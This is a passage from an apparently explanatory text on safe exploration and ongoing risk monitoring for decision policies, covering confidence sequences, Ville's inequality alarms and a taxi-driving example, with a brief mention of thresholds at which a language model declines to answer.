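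The algorithm gets its first safe data from a policy that meets the limits with room to spare. It has to know this policy and its exact constraint values. In the taxi example, style A could be this policy. Its harm rate of 0.02 leaves enough room to try C on about 8 per cent of trips even if C harmed every passenger. If the constraint values are unknown, a variant estimates them cautiously and still avoids violations. If no safe policy is known, another variant first has to find one, and its total violation stays below a constant however long it runs. The theory covers problems with a finite number of states and actions, so it does not extend directly to a car's cameras or a language model's prompts.

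### Checking a policy in use

Once a policy is running, the company observes its harm directly and no longer needs importance weights. It will want to check the results often, but the bounds used so far hold only for a number of records fixed in advance. If the company checks every day and acts on the first alarming or encouraging result, it has many chances to be wrong.

In *Safe Exploration for Optimizing Contextual Bandits*, Jagerman, Markov and de Rijke (2020) present an algorithm that learns a new policy while an old one runs. It switches when the lower bound on the new policy's return is above the upper bound on the old one's. They prove that at any one time the chance of switching to a worse policy is at most 2δ. But the algorithm recomputes the bounds after every record, and the theorem does not limit the chance of making such a switch at least once during the run.

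A confidence sequence solves this problem by holding at all times at once:

Pr(J_c(π) ≤ U_t for every t ≥ 1) ≥ 1 − δ

A simple way to build one is to allow the k-th check an error rate of 6δ/(π²k²), where π is again the number. These rates add up to δ over infinitely many checks. By the 52nd weekly check, Hoeffding's margin is about twice as wide as for a single check.

*Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) describes a sharper tool, Ville's inequality. It applies to a non-negative score that starts at 1 and is not expected to grow while a hypothesis is true. Under that hypothesis, the chance that the score ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ. For the taxi company, the hypothesis is that the harm rate is at most 0.10. The company multiplies the score by 1.5 after each harmful trip and by 0.944 after each harmless one, and raises an alarm if the score reaches 20. If the hypothesis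 is true, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5 per cent.

If the car is driving in style C, the alarm takes about 250 trips on average to go off. About 37 passengers come to harm in that time, compared with 25 if the harm rate were at the limit. The alarm would usually not go off at a harm rate of 0.11, because the score's multipliers suit a rate of 0.15. To detect such rates, the company can average several scores with different multipliers, but this makes the alarm slower.

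Confidence sequences also work for policies not yet in use. *Anytime-valid Optimal Policy Identification* (2026) uses a version from Ian Waudby-Smith and colleagues (2024) that allows the logging policy to change over time. A company could therefore combine records from successive rounds of data collection and test a new setting after each round.

*When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) applies the same idea to a control with many settings, the confidence threshold below which a language model declines to answer. The monitor keeps an upper bound for each possible threshold, dividing δ among them, and always uses the lowest threshold whose bound is within the limit. The paper also analyses an alternative method that adjusts its threshold by trial and error. That method can learn how risky a region is only by giving answers there, so when conditions change it violates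 the limit while it learns.

Conditions can change even if the policy stays the same, for instance when a new group of riders starts using the service. The alarm in *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) compares a lower confidence sequence for the current risk with an upper bound on the risk measured before release. If the alarm sounds, the company can return to its most cautious certified policy, although that certificate also assumed the old mix of trips. A monitor can detect harm only after it has happened and someone has reported it. If a drug's side effects take months to appear, a hospital may treat many patients at an unsafe setting before the alarm sounds.
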